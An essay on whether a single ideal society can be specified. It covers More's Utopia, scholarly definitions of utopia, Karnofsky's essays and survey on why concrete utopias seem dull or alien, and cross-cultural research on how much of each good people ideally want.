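# Can one ideal society be specified, or is a choice among imperfect designs the better aim?

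## What would it mean to specify an ideal society?

A utopia is an imagined society that its author presents as much better than the present one, or as the best possible. Philosophers, novelists and political organisers have written utopias under that name since the sixteenth century, and Plato wrote one long before. To specify an ideal society, a writer has to describe how people there would live, not just list the society's values. This includes who owns the land, who cleans the sewers, how children grow up and what happens to someone who wants to leave.

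In *Visualizing Utopia* (2021), Holden Karnofsky expected most readers to find each of the utopias he sketched either too conservative (better than today, but not good enough) or too radical (too likely to lose parts of life they value). In this debate, "conservative" and "radical" describe how far a utopia is from today's world, not political leanings. Karnofsky hoped that people would improve the world in small steps instead of designing a perfect one and then building it. Should those who care about the long run still try to work out the one ideal society, or should they choose among imperfect designs?

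### From More's island to a modern definition

Thomas More, an English statesman and scholar, coined the word "utopia" for a book he published in Latin in 1516. It is a pun on the Greek for "no place" (*ou-topos*) and "good place" (*eu-topos*). A short poem at the front of the book, translated in More's *Utopia & Selected Epigrams* (2023), makes the pun explicit by saying that the ancients called the island No Place because so few people lived there, and that it now deserves the name Good Place.

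Raphael Hythloday, a fictional traveller who has lived on the island, describes it. Its people hold property in common and use no money. *Utopia, or What is Left of the Future?*, a short history of the idea, lists free health care, short working hours and some freedom of religion among their other advantages. They also rely heavily on slaves. They need permission to travel between districts, and anyone who twice travels without it faces slavery for life. In More's *Utopia*, Hythloday still calls the island the best commonwealth in the world and the only one that deserves the name. The narrator, also called More, thinks several of its customs are absurd, above all the life in common without money. But he admits at the end that there is much in Utopia he would "rather wish, than hope" to see at home. Scholars still disagree about whether the real More meant the island as a model, a satire or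 a diversion.

"Utopia" came to name a literary genre only in the nineteenth century, as Fitting notes in *A Short History of Utopian Studies* (2009). By then some socialists were drawing up much more detailed plans. David Leopold's *On Marxian Utopophobia* describes how the French writer Charles Fourier set out the working day of typical members of his future community hour by hour, and how the Welsh reformer Robert Owen worked out divorce procedures with cooling-off periods. Most of the problems arise with concrete utopias, which are those described in enough detail for a reader to picture daily life in them.

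*In Defense of Utopia* (Sargent, 2006) defines a utopia in the broad sense as "a non-existent society described in considerable detail", normally with a location in time and space. Many scholars of the subject can work with this definition, which comes from the political scientist Lyman Tower Sargent. A utopia is a eutopia, which is what most people mean by "utopia", if its author meant readers of the day to see it as considerably better than their own society, and a dystopia if its author meant them to see it as considerably worse.

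This definition depends on what the author intended, so a utopia that every reader detests is still a utopia. The society also need only be "considerably better", not the best. Sargent complains that writers on the subject keep using the word "perfect", which in English suggests something finished and beyond change. More made no such claim for his island. Edward Bellamy changed the society of his novel *Looking Backward* when he wrote the sequel, and H. G. Wells described the utopia in *Men Like Gods* as changing rapidly. Sargent can think of no utopia that fits the word except some myths of an earthly paradise and some Victorian pictures of heaven. He compares the typical utopia to a photograph, which shows a single moment of a society that has a past and will have a future.

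### How good is "ideal"?

Leopold defines utopia more narrowly than Sargent does, as a detailed description of an ideal society that nobody has yet realised. He deliberately leaves "ideal" open, so readers can take it to mean the best society we can imagine, the best that is feasible, or the best that people can reach from where they are now. Sargent's standard, a society much better than ours, is lower than any of these.

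In the best society imaginable, nobody has to clean the sewers, or the work is done by someone who loves it. The best feasible society has to work with people roughly as they are and with the resources that exist, so it must settle who does the job and what they get for it. In More's Utopia, certain religious citizens volunteer for the hardest and dirtiest work. Such a design is feasible only if enough people would volunteer. A feasible society may still be out of reach if, for instance, the only way to get there is through a civil war. And anyone can see, without a theory of the ideal, that a society in which sewer workers fall ill less often and earn more is better than ours in that respect.

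An objection based on one of these standards may not affect the others. Someone who claims only that a society would be best in principle can accept that it would never work, since that objection concerns feasibility. Similarly, showing that we cannot get to a society from here does not refute the claim that people already living there would live well.

### Four claims that often travel together

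Someone who puts forward an ideal society tends to take several things for granted at once. They are easier to assess apart:

1. **Existence.** A single society is better than every other.
2. **Knowledge.** People could find out how possible societies rank, and therefore which is best, if one is.
3. **Description.** Someone could describe the society in question so that readers recognise it as good.
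4. **Agreement.** People would agree on it as the one to aim for.

Imagine a hundred families sailing to an empty island who must choose one set of rules before they land. They can farm the land in common or divide it into private plots.

Existence fails if common land brings more security and private plots more independence, and neither plan is better overall. The families may still know everything about both plans, find the description of common land attractive, and agree on it because they have to pick something. Knowledge fails if common land is the best plan, but only because of its effect on the character of their great-grandchildren, who will have no other island to compare with. The families may still like the description and agree on the plan, but they will be right only by luck. Description fails if they have lived on common land for twenty years, have good grounds for thinking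 it the best arrangement, and all want to keep it, but every letter they send home makes it sound unattractive. Agreement fails if study would show common land to be best and everyone who reads about it can see that it is good, but the strongest farmers still want their own plots.

More's book already separates some of these claims. Hythloday has no doubt that the best commonwealth exists and that he has seen it. The Utopians are less sure that they know which is best. In their public prayers they thank God that they were born under the happiest government in the world, but ask Him to tell them if there is a better one. Hoping for agreement, they also ask Him to bring the rest of the world to the same rules of life if theirs is the best. The narrator still does not agree after hearing Hythloday describe Utopia in detail.

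Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century historian of ideas, drew a similar distinction. On David Sidorsky's account, Berlin identified three assumptions behind the ideal he attacked: that questions about how to live have one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find such answers, and that the answers are all compatible. The first two are close to the questions of existence and knowledge. The third also bears on existence, because if the right answer about liberty conflicts with the right answer about equality, no society can fully realize both.

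The American philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, found the idea of one best society for everyone incredible, and the idea that "we now know enough to describe it" even more incredible. He asked his readers to imagine cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and then to explain why the reasons for smiling at them do not apply to us. This example challenges only our claim to know what the best society is, since the cavemen would look just as foolish if one did exist.

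In *The framework for utopia*, a study of Nozick, Ralf Bader distinguishes a society that is best for everyone from one that is best for each of its own members. The claim that an ideal society exists concerns the first kind. If people differ enough in what they want, there could be many societies of the second kind and none that suits all of humanity. Bader also notes that talk of a best world presupposes an upper limit on how good worlds can get. Without one, every society would have a better one above it, so none would be the best.

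Karnofsky distinguishes whether an ideal society can be described from whether one could exist. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he blames the poor reception of utopias on the difficulty of describing them and denies that the idea itself is doomed. He later allows that a glorious future may be possible even though nobody can now describe it satisfyingly or get others to agree on it. But he defends the possibility of a future far better than the present, which is a weaker claim than that an ideal society could exist. Someone could accept it and still think the notion of a single best society is confused.

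### Other things to aim at

Those who doubt one or more of these claims have proposed other targets. People can rank the societies within their reach and choose the best, without first defining a perfect one. Several societies can exist side by side, and people can choose among them, an arrangement Nozick favoured. Or people can aim for a situation that keeps most choices open until they know more.

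Two people can share one of these targets for different reasons, and what would change their minds depends on those reasons. One person might compare imperfect designs because she thinks there is no best society. No discovery of the best society could change her mind, since on her view there is none to discover. Another might compare them because he thinks there is a best society but we don't know what it is. He should stop if somebody finds it. A third might think the best society is already well known, but see no need to mention it when choosing between two flawed pension schemes.

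The case for many communities divides in the same way. On Bader's reading, Nozick favours them mainly because people differ in what they value and in how much weight they give to values they share. If everyone wanted the same thing, one community would do. But there is also an argument for those who believe in a single best society. They do not yet know what it looks like, and trying out many communities is a better way to find it than designing it. The variety would then be a means of search, and could in principle end once the best society was found.

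Ignorance is the obvious reason to keep choices open. Leopold examines another argument, often attributed to Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels by commentators, that a blueprint limits the freedom of later generations to decide for themselves what kind of society to live in. Leopold does not think this argument succeeds against all blueprints. It differs from the argument from ignorance, though, because it would apply just as much to a blueprint with no mistakes.

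### Lock-in, and two kinds of pluralism

The opposite of keeping choices open is lock-in, which occurs when nobody can any longer change a state of affairs, such as a set of values or institutions. Something can last a long time without being locked in, as when a constitution stands for three centuries because each generation prefers to keep it. A ten-year-old constitution is locked in if nobody has any means of amending it.

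Utopian writers have usually wanted their societies to last. Hythloday praises the Utopian system as likely "to be of great continuance", because its people have rooted out ambition and faction. The literary critic Northrop Frye observed that most utopias contain safeguards against radical change in their structure, which he considered a fault. Sargent disagrees, saying that people who have finally got something to work will naturally want to protect it, and that preventing radical change still leaves room for smaller changes. That is reasonable if the society does work, but if its founders were wrong about that, the same safeguards protect their mistake, and tighter safeguards bring the society closer to lock-in. The Utopians' prayer for news of a better government makes sense only if they could still adopt one.

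"Pluralism" also has two meanings here, one a theory about values and the other a way of arranging society. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and cannot be reduced to one. In a passage that First Things' *The One and the Many* quotes, Berlin recalls that it came as something of a shock to realise that the supreme values people have pursued, now and in the past, need not all be compatible. A plurality of communities is an arrangement in which different groups live side by side under different rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) also warns against confusing value pluralism with political pluralism, which concerns the limits that governments may place on people's freedom and is also often called "value pluralism".

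Value pluralism and a society of many different communities are connected, but neither requires the other. Daniel Weinstock, in *Moral pluralism* (1998), mentions as one possible implication of the theory that a society may contain radically different but equally permissible moralities. But a value pluralist might think that liberty and equality conflict and still want one set of laws for everybody, with a single compromise between the two. And someone who believes that happiness is the only thing of value may want a great many communities, because life in a fishing village makes some people happy and others miserable.

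## Why does every concrete utopia seem too conservative or too radical?

Utopian writers have described better societies for centuries, but few of their readers have wanted to live in them. Alexander Gray, a historian of socialist ideas, wrote in *The Socialist Tradition* that nobody had yet described a utopia in which "any sane man" would agree to live if he could escape, a remark Nozick quotes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Gray knew the literature well, and *A History of Socialist Thought*, a 1946 review in The Spectator, found his book scholarly and unusually candid. But his claim is universal, so a single sane person willing to live in one of these utopias would refute it. Gray thought utopias would be boring because people in a perfect society have nothing left to strive for. This explanation is inadequate as it stands because, as Sargent pointed out, hardly any utopian author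 claims perfection.

George Orwell had already looked for a better reason in "Can Socialists Be Happy?", published in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943). He noted that H. G. Wells's utopias have no war, poverty, disease, overwork or superstition. Everyone wants to be rid of these, but Orwell doubted that anyone wanted to live in Wells's "garden suburb infested by naked schoolmarms". Morton (1952), in *The English Utopia*, suspected that Wells had doubts too, because he would probably not have written so many utopias if one had satisfied him. Orwell thought Jonathan Swift did no better. The Houyhnhnms in the last part of *Gulliver's Travels* are sensible horses who never quarrel, choose their mates on eugenic principles and seem rather glad to die.

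Orwell thought that people can picture happiness only by contrast. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy at dinner because they don't usually get enough to eat. Similarly, overworked peasants imagined heaven as endless rest. Orwell compared the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. He remained a socialist, but he held that socialism's real aim was human brotherhood, that happiness might only ever be a by-product, and that socialists should avoid detailed prophecy.

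A lack of contrast may explain why some utopias bore their readers. But Orwell himself noticed that others frighten them, and a lack of contrast doesn't explain the fear as well.

### Dull, homogeneous and alien

In the first of his two essays of December 2021, Karnofsky tried to explain both reactions. The question mattered to him because he thought people who cannot picture a good future will underrate what humanity stands to lose. He found little help among specialists. When he asked people at the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies why they had come, they commonly said it was close by, and much of the talk there was about dystopias.

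One explanation for the general contempt for utopias is that people may fear anyone who aims at one will think any amount of violence is justified. Karnofsky linked this fear to the history of Communism and to Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin. He was not convinced by the explanation, because strong views about what the law should be today carry the same risk and few people scorn those. He thought the problem was how utopias are described.

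His main example is *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Karnofsky relies on Wikipedia's summary of it. Members work about four hours a day, can choose a new place to work each day, and earn extra leisure by taking on unpleasant jobs. They spend the rest of their time on music, chess, tennis or whatever else they enjoy. Karnofsky grants that each of these arrangements sounds like an improvement for most people, but when he puts them together he pictures fake smiles, half-hearted tennis and a vague pressure not to complain. The stranger details include communal child-rearing, a taboo on personal thanks, and a code of self-control that counsellors help members follow. With these added, he imagines people too scared to challenge rules that nobody visibly enforces.

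Some of this reaction may come from reading a summary, which keeps the timetable and leaves out the characters. Almost any life sounds bleak when described that way. But Orwell knew Wells's novels at first hand and reacted in much the same way, disliking the society as a whole even though he liked everything on the list.

One of the three faults Karnofsky finds in detailed utopias is that they tend to sound dull, because their authors remove conflict and difficulty, and people get much of their satisfaction from dealing with these. Friends often grow close by getting through something hard together, and a lot of humour is at somebody's expense. A reader who imagines a world without conflict may therefore be imagining one without her friendships as she knows them. The utopias Karnofsky considers most successful today are *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Both set most of their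 action where an advanced civilisation meets a hostile one, so the audience spends little time in the utopia itself.

Detailed utopias also sound homogeneous. An author who wants to show daily life has to describe a particular way of living, which will appeal to only a small part of the population. If everyone in the book seems to live that way, readers suspect coercion, even when the routine is as pleasant as four hours of work and an evening of chess.

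Concrete utopias also sound alien. People value many things about their lives that they could not easily name, and no invented world is as rich as the real one, so readers feel that something is missing without knowing what. The feeling gets stronger the further the society is from their own. Karnofsky thinks a description of today's world could easily have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, or even fifty, although he thinks today's world is probably much better than theirs. On his view, a society can seem alien and still be a good place to live.

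Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) has all three faults on purpose. The state genetically engineers and raises children. One young man recalls with horror that he once had to wait nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted. A character known as the Savage asks for poetry, danger and sin, and ends up claiming the right to be unhappy and even to catch typhoid. Readers admire Huxley for turning a utopia into a dystopia, but Karnofsky suspects this is easier than it looks, because a detailed description of any future already makes people uneasy and Huxley only had to exaggerate. This slightly undersells the novel, since a state that designs its citizens to be content would give readers something to object to even if life there were lively, varied and familiar.

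### The trouble with leaving out the details

An author can avoid all three faults by describing less. Karnofsky's example is Nozick's arrangement of many communities, which includes no picture of daily life, so readers can assume they will keep whatever they like about their own lives. But Karnofsky objects that this also makes the society hard to picture and not very compelling. A utopian author therefore risks either putting readers off with details or failing to interest them.

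His case against abstract utopias is the weaker half of the argument. In his own survey, people most liked a fairly abstract description about freedom. Nozick also thought that vagueness could be all too attractive. He wrote that groups that want to remake the whole of society on one pattern are shrewd not to describe it in detail, because the vaguer the picture, the more each follower can assume that it is exactly what he wants.

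Suppose a party promises a society of free and equal neighbours. A farmer expects this to let him keep his land, while a labourer expects to get some of it. Both vote for the party and discover their disagreement when surveyors arrive to divide the land. An abstract utopia can win wide approval in this way even if there is no one society that all its supporters want.

### From a world without cancer to constant pleasure

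In his second essay, Karnofsky tried to escape the dilemma by sketching several utopias instead of one and ordering them by how much they differ from today's world. He assumed each would have all the wealth, technology and good policy it needed, so our inability to build any of them now isn't an objection.

Karnofsky's most conservative example is a world exactly like today's except that cancer does not exist. People still suffer, struggle and die of other things, and nobody has to give up anything they would miss. The same approach could also remove other diseases, hunger, racism, sexism, and violence to which the victim has not consented, which would still allow boxing. Hardly anyone would turn this world down, but it isn't very inspiring, and Karnofsky does not regard it as a utopia in the traditional sense.

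The next example is a world of very ambitious art, games and science. Everyone has effortless good health, enough to live on comfortably, and control over their own body and property. One work of art lets the audience live through the first fifty years of an invented person's life. The person falls in love, marries and, after many ups and downs, goes through a slow and painful divorce, then wanders into a bar where a band is playing a song that fits the moment perfectly. Critics review the whole experience as a song. The games include realistic wars in which players who die just leave the game.

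Much of today's world survives. People still trade, raise families, practise religions and argue about taste, and those who make popular things get richer than others. Many want to be admired as artists, critics or athletes, and some fail and end up disappointed and jealous. But a significant part of the present economy disappears, and people no longer need to rely on an employer or a government for a decent life. In a later post, *Utopia links*, Karnofsky recommended *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso* to anyone who wants a feel for such a world. The people in them have plenty of drama, but little of it concerns violence or poverty. He added that viewers who don't like the people won't want to live there, and should try more than one show.

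Karnofsky expects some readers to object that they want to do something more meaningful than entertainment or science, such as saving lives. He replies that most people do not save lives now, and that those who do seem no happier or more fulfilled. But a surgeon may think it mattered that her patients needed her, and telling her she would have been just as happy designing games does not address that concern.

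A more radical version keeps the art, the games and most of the careers, but nearly everyone has become much calmer through meditation and similar practices. They suffer less when they fail, envy others less and are slower to look down on anyone. Karnofsky admits that this world feels a bit more dull, homogeneous and alien than the previous one, though it has less suffering.

At the radical end of the range, everyone is as happy as possible all the time. That could mean a stupor of simple pleasure, a state of enlightened acceptance, or one nice moment repeated forever, with no memory of earlier repetitions, so it never gets boring. Nothing else about today's world has to remain. Karnofsky includes this possibility for completeness and recognizes that many people see it as a dystopia.

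### Why each step has a price

Cancer is easy to give up because almost nothing that people value depends on it. Jealousy is harder to give up because, although it hurts, it comes from caring how one compares with others, and so does a good deal of ambition. A reader who hears that jealousy has gone may wonder whether ambition went with it. As a utopia removes more suffering, readers have less reason to complain that it is not good enough, but more reason to complain that they would lose too much, because the suffering left to remove is increasingly bound up with what they love about their lives.

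In a blog post that Karnofsky quotes, the economist Robin Hanson gives a less flattering account of what readers fear losing. He argues that people say they want peace, fraternity and comfort for everyone but really crave fights in which they might rise relative to others. A utopia has little room for such fights. If Hanson is right, dullness is the smaller problem, because it may be possible to give everyone an interesting life but not to let everyone win. The world of art and games handles this fairly well by keeping the contests and limiting the harm of defeat, though the losers are still disappointed.

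A given reader may find no satisfying compromise between a utopia that is too conservative and one that is too radical. She needs a design for which both complaints are mild. If, as the designs become more radical, she starts to miss her present life long before the world is good enough for her, no such design exists, and a moderately radical one may seem to her both too timid and too strange.

Karnofsky is more hopeful. He expects most readers to reject each of his worlds, but he wants to convince them that some point on the line would satisfy them. These claims are compatible. If readers split into four equal groups, and each group likes exactly one of the four worlds, then three quarters of readers will reject each world, but nobody will reject all four.

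He writes, "There isn't necessarily any particular world that everyone could agree on as a utopia," and gives the example of economic inequality, which some people think it important to eliminate and others to preserve. This is a cautious claim about agreement, and he does not conclude that utopia is impossible.

Karnofsky gives little support for the claim that every reader has a satisfying point on the line from conservative to radical. None of his four worlds satisfies him. The only arrangement he finds somewhat satisfying lets each person choose among the four, and that is not a point on the line. His favourite point may lie between two of the worlds, but he does not try to locate it.

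### Three readers on one line

Suppose we number the line from 0 (today's world without cancer) to 4 (constant pleasure). Ruth likes point 0 best, Omar likes point 2 and Ilse likes point 4. Each scores a design as 5 minus its distance from their favourite point, so Ruth gives a design at point 3 a score of 2.

| Design at point | Ruth | Omar | Ilse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
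| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3.00 |

The best single design is at point 2, with an average score of 3.67 out of 5. Moving it slightly towards Ruth would raise her score as much as it lowered Ilse's, and Omar's would fall a little. Ruth finds the design at point 2 too radical and Ilse finds it too conservative. If each could live at their favourite point, all three would score 5.

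Ruth and Ilse both understand the design at point 2, but they want different things, so better writing could not close this gap. It might reduce dullness, homogeneity and alienness, which can all come from the way an author describes a society.

The example assumes that readers differ along only one dimension, but real readers differ along several. One might want today's economy with a monk's calm, and another might want to abolish both private property and computer games. Neither has an obvious place on Karnofsky's line. Omar may generally like the middle of the line and still be miserable in a particular world there if it offers only games and no mountains. A single design could then average less than 3.67, while separate choice would still give everyone 5 if there were enough designs. Averaging also assumes that a point means as much to Ruth as to Ilse.

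The other large assumption is that none of the three cares how the others live. Suppose instead that each loses one point for every person who lives in a different kind of society. Separate choice now gives everyone 5 minus 2, or 3, which is less than the 3.67 from the single design. The two arrangements are equal when the loss is two thirds of a point per person. Some people do care in this way. For example, a woman who thinks inequality is unjust will not be content to live in an equal village if people in the next village still have landlords.

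## Do people's reactions show that no ideal society exists?

If readers dislike every utopia they read about, perhaps no society could satisfy them. Karnofsky hoped to find research on which utopias appeal to which people, but found none and ran his own survey.

### A poll of utopias

Karnofsky reports in his second essay that he began with an anthology, *The Utopia Reader*. Most of the utopias in it were very old, and few appealed to him. He picked the most attractive, added some he had written himself, and showed them to several hundred people through Positly, an online service that recruits survey participants. Every description averaged below 4 on a five-point scale. Single properties scored higher, with "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all at 4.5 or more.

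Much of this gap could arise because a full description gives readers many features to dislike. Suppose it has twenty features, and each reader has a one in twenty chance of strongly disliking any given one. Each feature is then acceptable to 95 per cent of readers, but only about 36 per cent (0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times) will find nothing they strongly dislike. This calculation assumes that a reader who dislikes one feature is no more likely than others to dislike another. If a few readers account for most of the complaints, many more than 36 per cent will find nothing they strongly dislike.

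The three popular properties are also all absences, of hunger, violence and discrimination. Like Orwell's man with toothache, respondents could agree on what should stop without agreeing on what should follow. A monastery and a fairground could both have all three properties.

An average below 4 can also mean different things. A utopia averages 3.5 if half the respondents give it 5 and half give it 2, and also if half give it 4 and half give it 3. In the first case, half the respondents love the society and the other half can't stand it. In the second, nobody minds it much and nobody is excited about it.

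The winning description centred on freedom. People in it may do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything, and choose their own daily activities and their children's education. The result surprised Karnofsky because the respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. His government-focused utopia "performed horribly". *What if AI development goes well*, an essay defending the study of ideal institutions, treats the result as evidence that people dislike utopias that leave no room for different ways of living.

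But the winning description includes much more than freedom. Technology and wealth have put food, housing, education and entertainment within everyone's reach, and everyone feels happy, wealthy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. A society is hard to dislike when its description stipulates that everyone in it is happy. A version without the happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, so freedom probably has some appeal of its own. Yet the other leading descriptions also featured abundance, and even the shorter version may suggest it, because people who can do whatever they want, including buying any house in the city, presumably have the money to do so.

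A survey could test why people value freedom by asking them to rate four societies: free and rich, free and poor, unfree and rich, and unfree and poor. If freedom adds half a point to the rich society's score and nothing to the poor one's, respondents value freedom mainly for what it lets them do with wealth. If it adds half a point to both, they value it independently of wealth.

### How much of a good thing?

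Descriptions of whole societies confuse respondents with many details at once, so psychologists have tried asking about one good at a time. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested whether people would choose as much as possible of every good thing if there were no limits. Their first study covered 2,392 people in nine places, including Australia, China, Peru and Russia. The second covered 27 nations. The abstract reports 6,239 participants for the second study, but the final sample was 5,650 after the researchers excluded people who lived outside the country concerned or failed an attention check.

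Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. On the happiness scale, 0 meant "only sadness, no happiness ever" and 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". They also gave their ideal IQ and how long they would like to live, first if they aged normally and then if a magic pill kept them young. For lifespan, they could write "Forever".

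Most people asked for less than they could have had. The averages for the five scales clustered between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of participants chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose unbroken happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, after the researchers capped a few enormous answers. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and only 120 with the pill, although 29 per cent wanted to live forever.

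These answers help explain why readers recoil from a utopia of constant pleasure. *Preferences for the long-term future [an abandoned research idea]* describes how people also seem to be repelled by futures that maximise a few things they claim to value and remove everything else. One contributor to Scientific American's *What's Your Utopia?* wanted to eradicate cancer and every other serious disease but was happy to keep the common cold.

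None of this is strong evidence that an ideal society can't exist, though. Someone who wants 75 out of 100 for happiness has named an ideal level as definitely as someone who wants 100. If most people want some sadness in their lives, the best society may contain some, and designs that remove it all go too far.

Nor do we know what participants meant by 75. One woman may think that she ought to grieve when a friend dies, and would refuse a pill that prevented her grief. Another may want unbroken happiness but think, like Orwell, that nobody can feel happy without a contrast. The first woman's answer reflects her values, while the second's reflects her psychology. A comment on *The long-term future*, a survey of attitudes, makes a similar point about population. Someone who prefers a smaller world may still think that more happy people make a world better, but expect a larger world to contain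 more cases of extreme suffering.

Hornsey and colleagues expected people to ask for less in places shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, which they call holistic cultures. People in these cultures are more inclined to think that good and bad experiences come together, that everything keeps changing, and that a person is part of a web of relationships. Wanting the maximum for oneself can then seem futile and immature. As predicted, averages were lower in holistic cultures, at about 74 compared with 80 elsewhere in the first study and 72 compared with 78 in the second. With the magic pill, the median ideal lifespan was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere.

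People in some Asian countries tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which could have produced part of this difference. But the lifespan question had no scale, so this habit can't explain the answers to it. Two Asian countries, the mainly Christian Philippines and mainly Muslim Indonesia, also had two of the four highest averages among the 27 nations. The cultural explanation therefore looks better than one based on answering habits, although the researchers did not measure holistic thinking directly and the difference in ideal IQ was tiny in the second study. Political views had no clear link with people's averages on the five scales, though more conservative participants in the first study chose a slightly lower ideal IQ.

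The researchers also asked participants to choose ideal levels of nine qualities for their own country, including morality, equality of opportunity, freedom, creativity, national security and freedom from crime. Holistic and other cultures hardly differed in their choices. The first study found no reliable difference on any of the nine qualities, and the second found reliable differences only for freedom and creativity.

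These results don't show that the world agrees about the ideal society. The comparison was between two large groups of countries, and individual countries differed a lot. In the second study, the average ideal for society ranged from 61 in South Korea to 82 in the Philippines. Participants also rated each quality separately, so they never had to trade one off against another. Someone can ask for 80 per cent of perfect freedom and 80 per cent of perfect security without deciding whether the police may open her letters. The researchers also suggest that people may have found a perfect society harder to imagine than a perfect life, which would have made their answers noisier and any difference harder to detect.

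People may have chosen a lifespan by adding a little to what they know, since ninety years is only modestly longer than people in the nine places already live. But they do not seem to have simply started from life expectancy in their own country. In the second study, the South African median was 90 and the Japanese median 85, although the Japanese live much longer on average. Perhaps both groups started from a common notion of a ripe old age, which would still be a familiar starting point but would not depend on local conditions.

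### From dislike to non-existence

Poor ratings count most directly against two of the four claims in the case for an ideal society: that someone could describe it so that readers recognise it as good, and that people would agree to aim for it. To conclude from poor ratings that no ideal society exists, we must also assume that if one existed, somebody would have described it by now and readers would have recognised it as good.

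The first addition is doubtful. Several hundred people are enough to find out what people think of a few utopias, but surveying more people doesn't increase the number of utopias tested. The utopias in an anthology come mostly from novelists, who had to tell a story as well as design a society. Widespread dislike of them wouldn't show that an ideal society is impossible, just as five hundred people disliking the same six soups wouldn't show that good soup is impossible.

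The second addition matters more. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one society is best for everyone. If there is no such society, she thinks the chance that readers would dislike the usual descriptions is 99 per cent. If there is one, she still puts the chance at 95 per cent, because the usual descriptions are probably of other societies, and readers may dislike even a good one. When she learns that readers do dislike them, her confidence that a best society exists should fall from 50 per cent to 49. Now suppose she thought a best society would very likely have won readers over, and so put the chance of dislike at only 30 per cent if one existed. Her confidence should then fall to 23 per cent.

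The two cases involve the same reactions but differ in Anna's view of how people would react to a society that really was excellent.

### Visitors from the past

If we grant that life today is better than life in the past, we can ask how people of the past would react to it. A reader's comment on *What if AI development goes well* imagines explaining a modern Western country to an educated person from a medieval European kingdom. The head of state has no royal blood and no blessing from God. The children of peasants, including the girls, learn to read and do intellectual work. The economy depends on lending at interest, which the medieval person would expect God to punish with floods, plagues or famines. This person would be baffled, and the commenter concludes that any society transformed as thoroughly as ours will seem weird to the people who came before it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes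 about rationality and AI, argues similarly in his essay "Eutopia is Scary" that we should expect a truly better world to unsettle us.

If that is right, unease tells us little, since we would feel it about good and bad societies alike. But some of the visitor's objections may be better founded than others. He is wrong that lending causes floods, and could learn this by watching the weather for a few years. He may also notice that people rarely sing together and that many do not know their neighbours' names. That could be a real loss, and we may find it hard to feel because we have never lived any other way. Even if today's world is better overall, he could be right about some of what it lacks.

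People may also reject an ideal society because of how it is described. Suppose someone deaf from birth is told that at a string quartet concert, four people draw horsehair across strings for forty minutes while several hundred others keep still. Every detail is correct, but each one makes the evening sound worse because the description leaves out what makes it worthwhile. A future society might also depend on pleasures, friendships or kinds of understanding that nobody has had yet. An author who wants to give details has to use the goods we already know, and may end up describing a slightly improved version of the present.

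The alternative is an abstract utopia, which points towards something readers cannot yet grasp. Karnofsky gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" as another example. Bostrom asks readers to recall the best moments of their lives and treat them as a hint of what life could be like. This avoids making the future too small, but gives readers very little to judge. They can agree that something much better than their best moments would be wonderful, but they learn nothing about who would govern them.

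Appealing to unfamiliar goods also makes it too easy to excuse a bad society. The founder of any miserable commune can tell visitors that they would love it if they understood it. That claim is reasonable only if there is some way to check it. There is with the quartet, because many people who can follow the music think it is worth the effort, including some who went reluctantly the first time.

### One step at a time

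Karnofsky thinks much of the shock comes from seeing all the changes at once. Many things about the modern world would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but a person who lived through those years one step at a time might feel all right about them.

His example is the change in sexual norms. In *Brave New World*, Huxley imagined a society in which people treated sex casually and monogamy had disappeared. Many people today, in many settings, are about as casual as Huxley's characters, but those who want to be monogamous are generally under no pressure to stop. He thinks the changes have done more good than harm. Different people made different choices and had time to see how they turned out, whereas Huxley's readers had pictured everyone changing together.

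He imagines something similar happening with emotional calm. Suppose it becomes fairly easy to stop feeling much jealousy or disappointment. Many people take up the practice, others begin to complain that it is making the world less interesting, and part of the world decides to do without it. A novelist describing a uniformly calm society would leave out this argument and the people who chose not to change.

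So he thinks people are justified in resisting a very different world when they haven't gone through the steps that lead to it. This is compatible with his hope that such a world could be good. A patient can be right to refuse an untested drug, even if it would cure her.

But a series of acceptable steps can also lead somewhere bad. Suppose a town has a hundred old trees. Every year the council cuts one down and spends the money on something useful, such as a bus shelter. The residents approve each time, because one tree makes little difference. After a century the town has many useful things but no old trees. This would have appalled the first residents, but the last ones don't mind because they have never sat under an old tree.

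Step-by-step approval therefore does not settle whether the change was an improvement. The townspeople may have learned that trees matter less than their ancestors thought, or they may just have got used to living without trees. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants shaped to fit what people can get, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

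Adaptation can also limit satisfaction. An essay on the site Reducing Suffering attributes the rarity of utopias partly to the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to get used to improvements and return to about their earlier level of happiness. If so, citizens of an excellent society might complain as much as we do, and their complaints would not show that it was no better than ours. The essay also suggests that people who had never known democracy might have expected it to lead to utopia, reasoning that leaders whom the people control cannot become tyrants. Readers can therefore misjudge a society in advance by approving of it as well as by recoiling from it.

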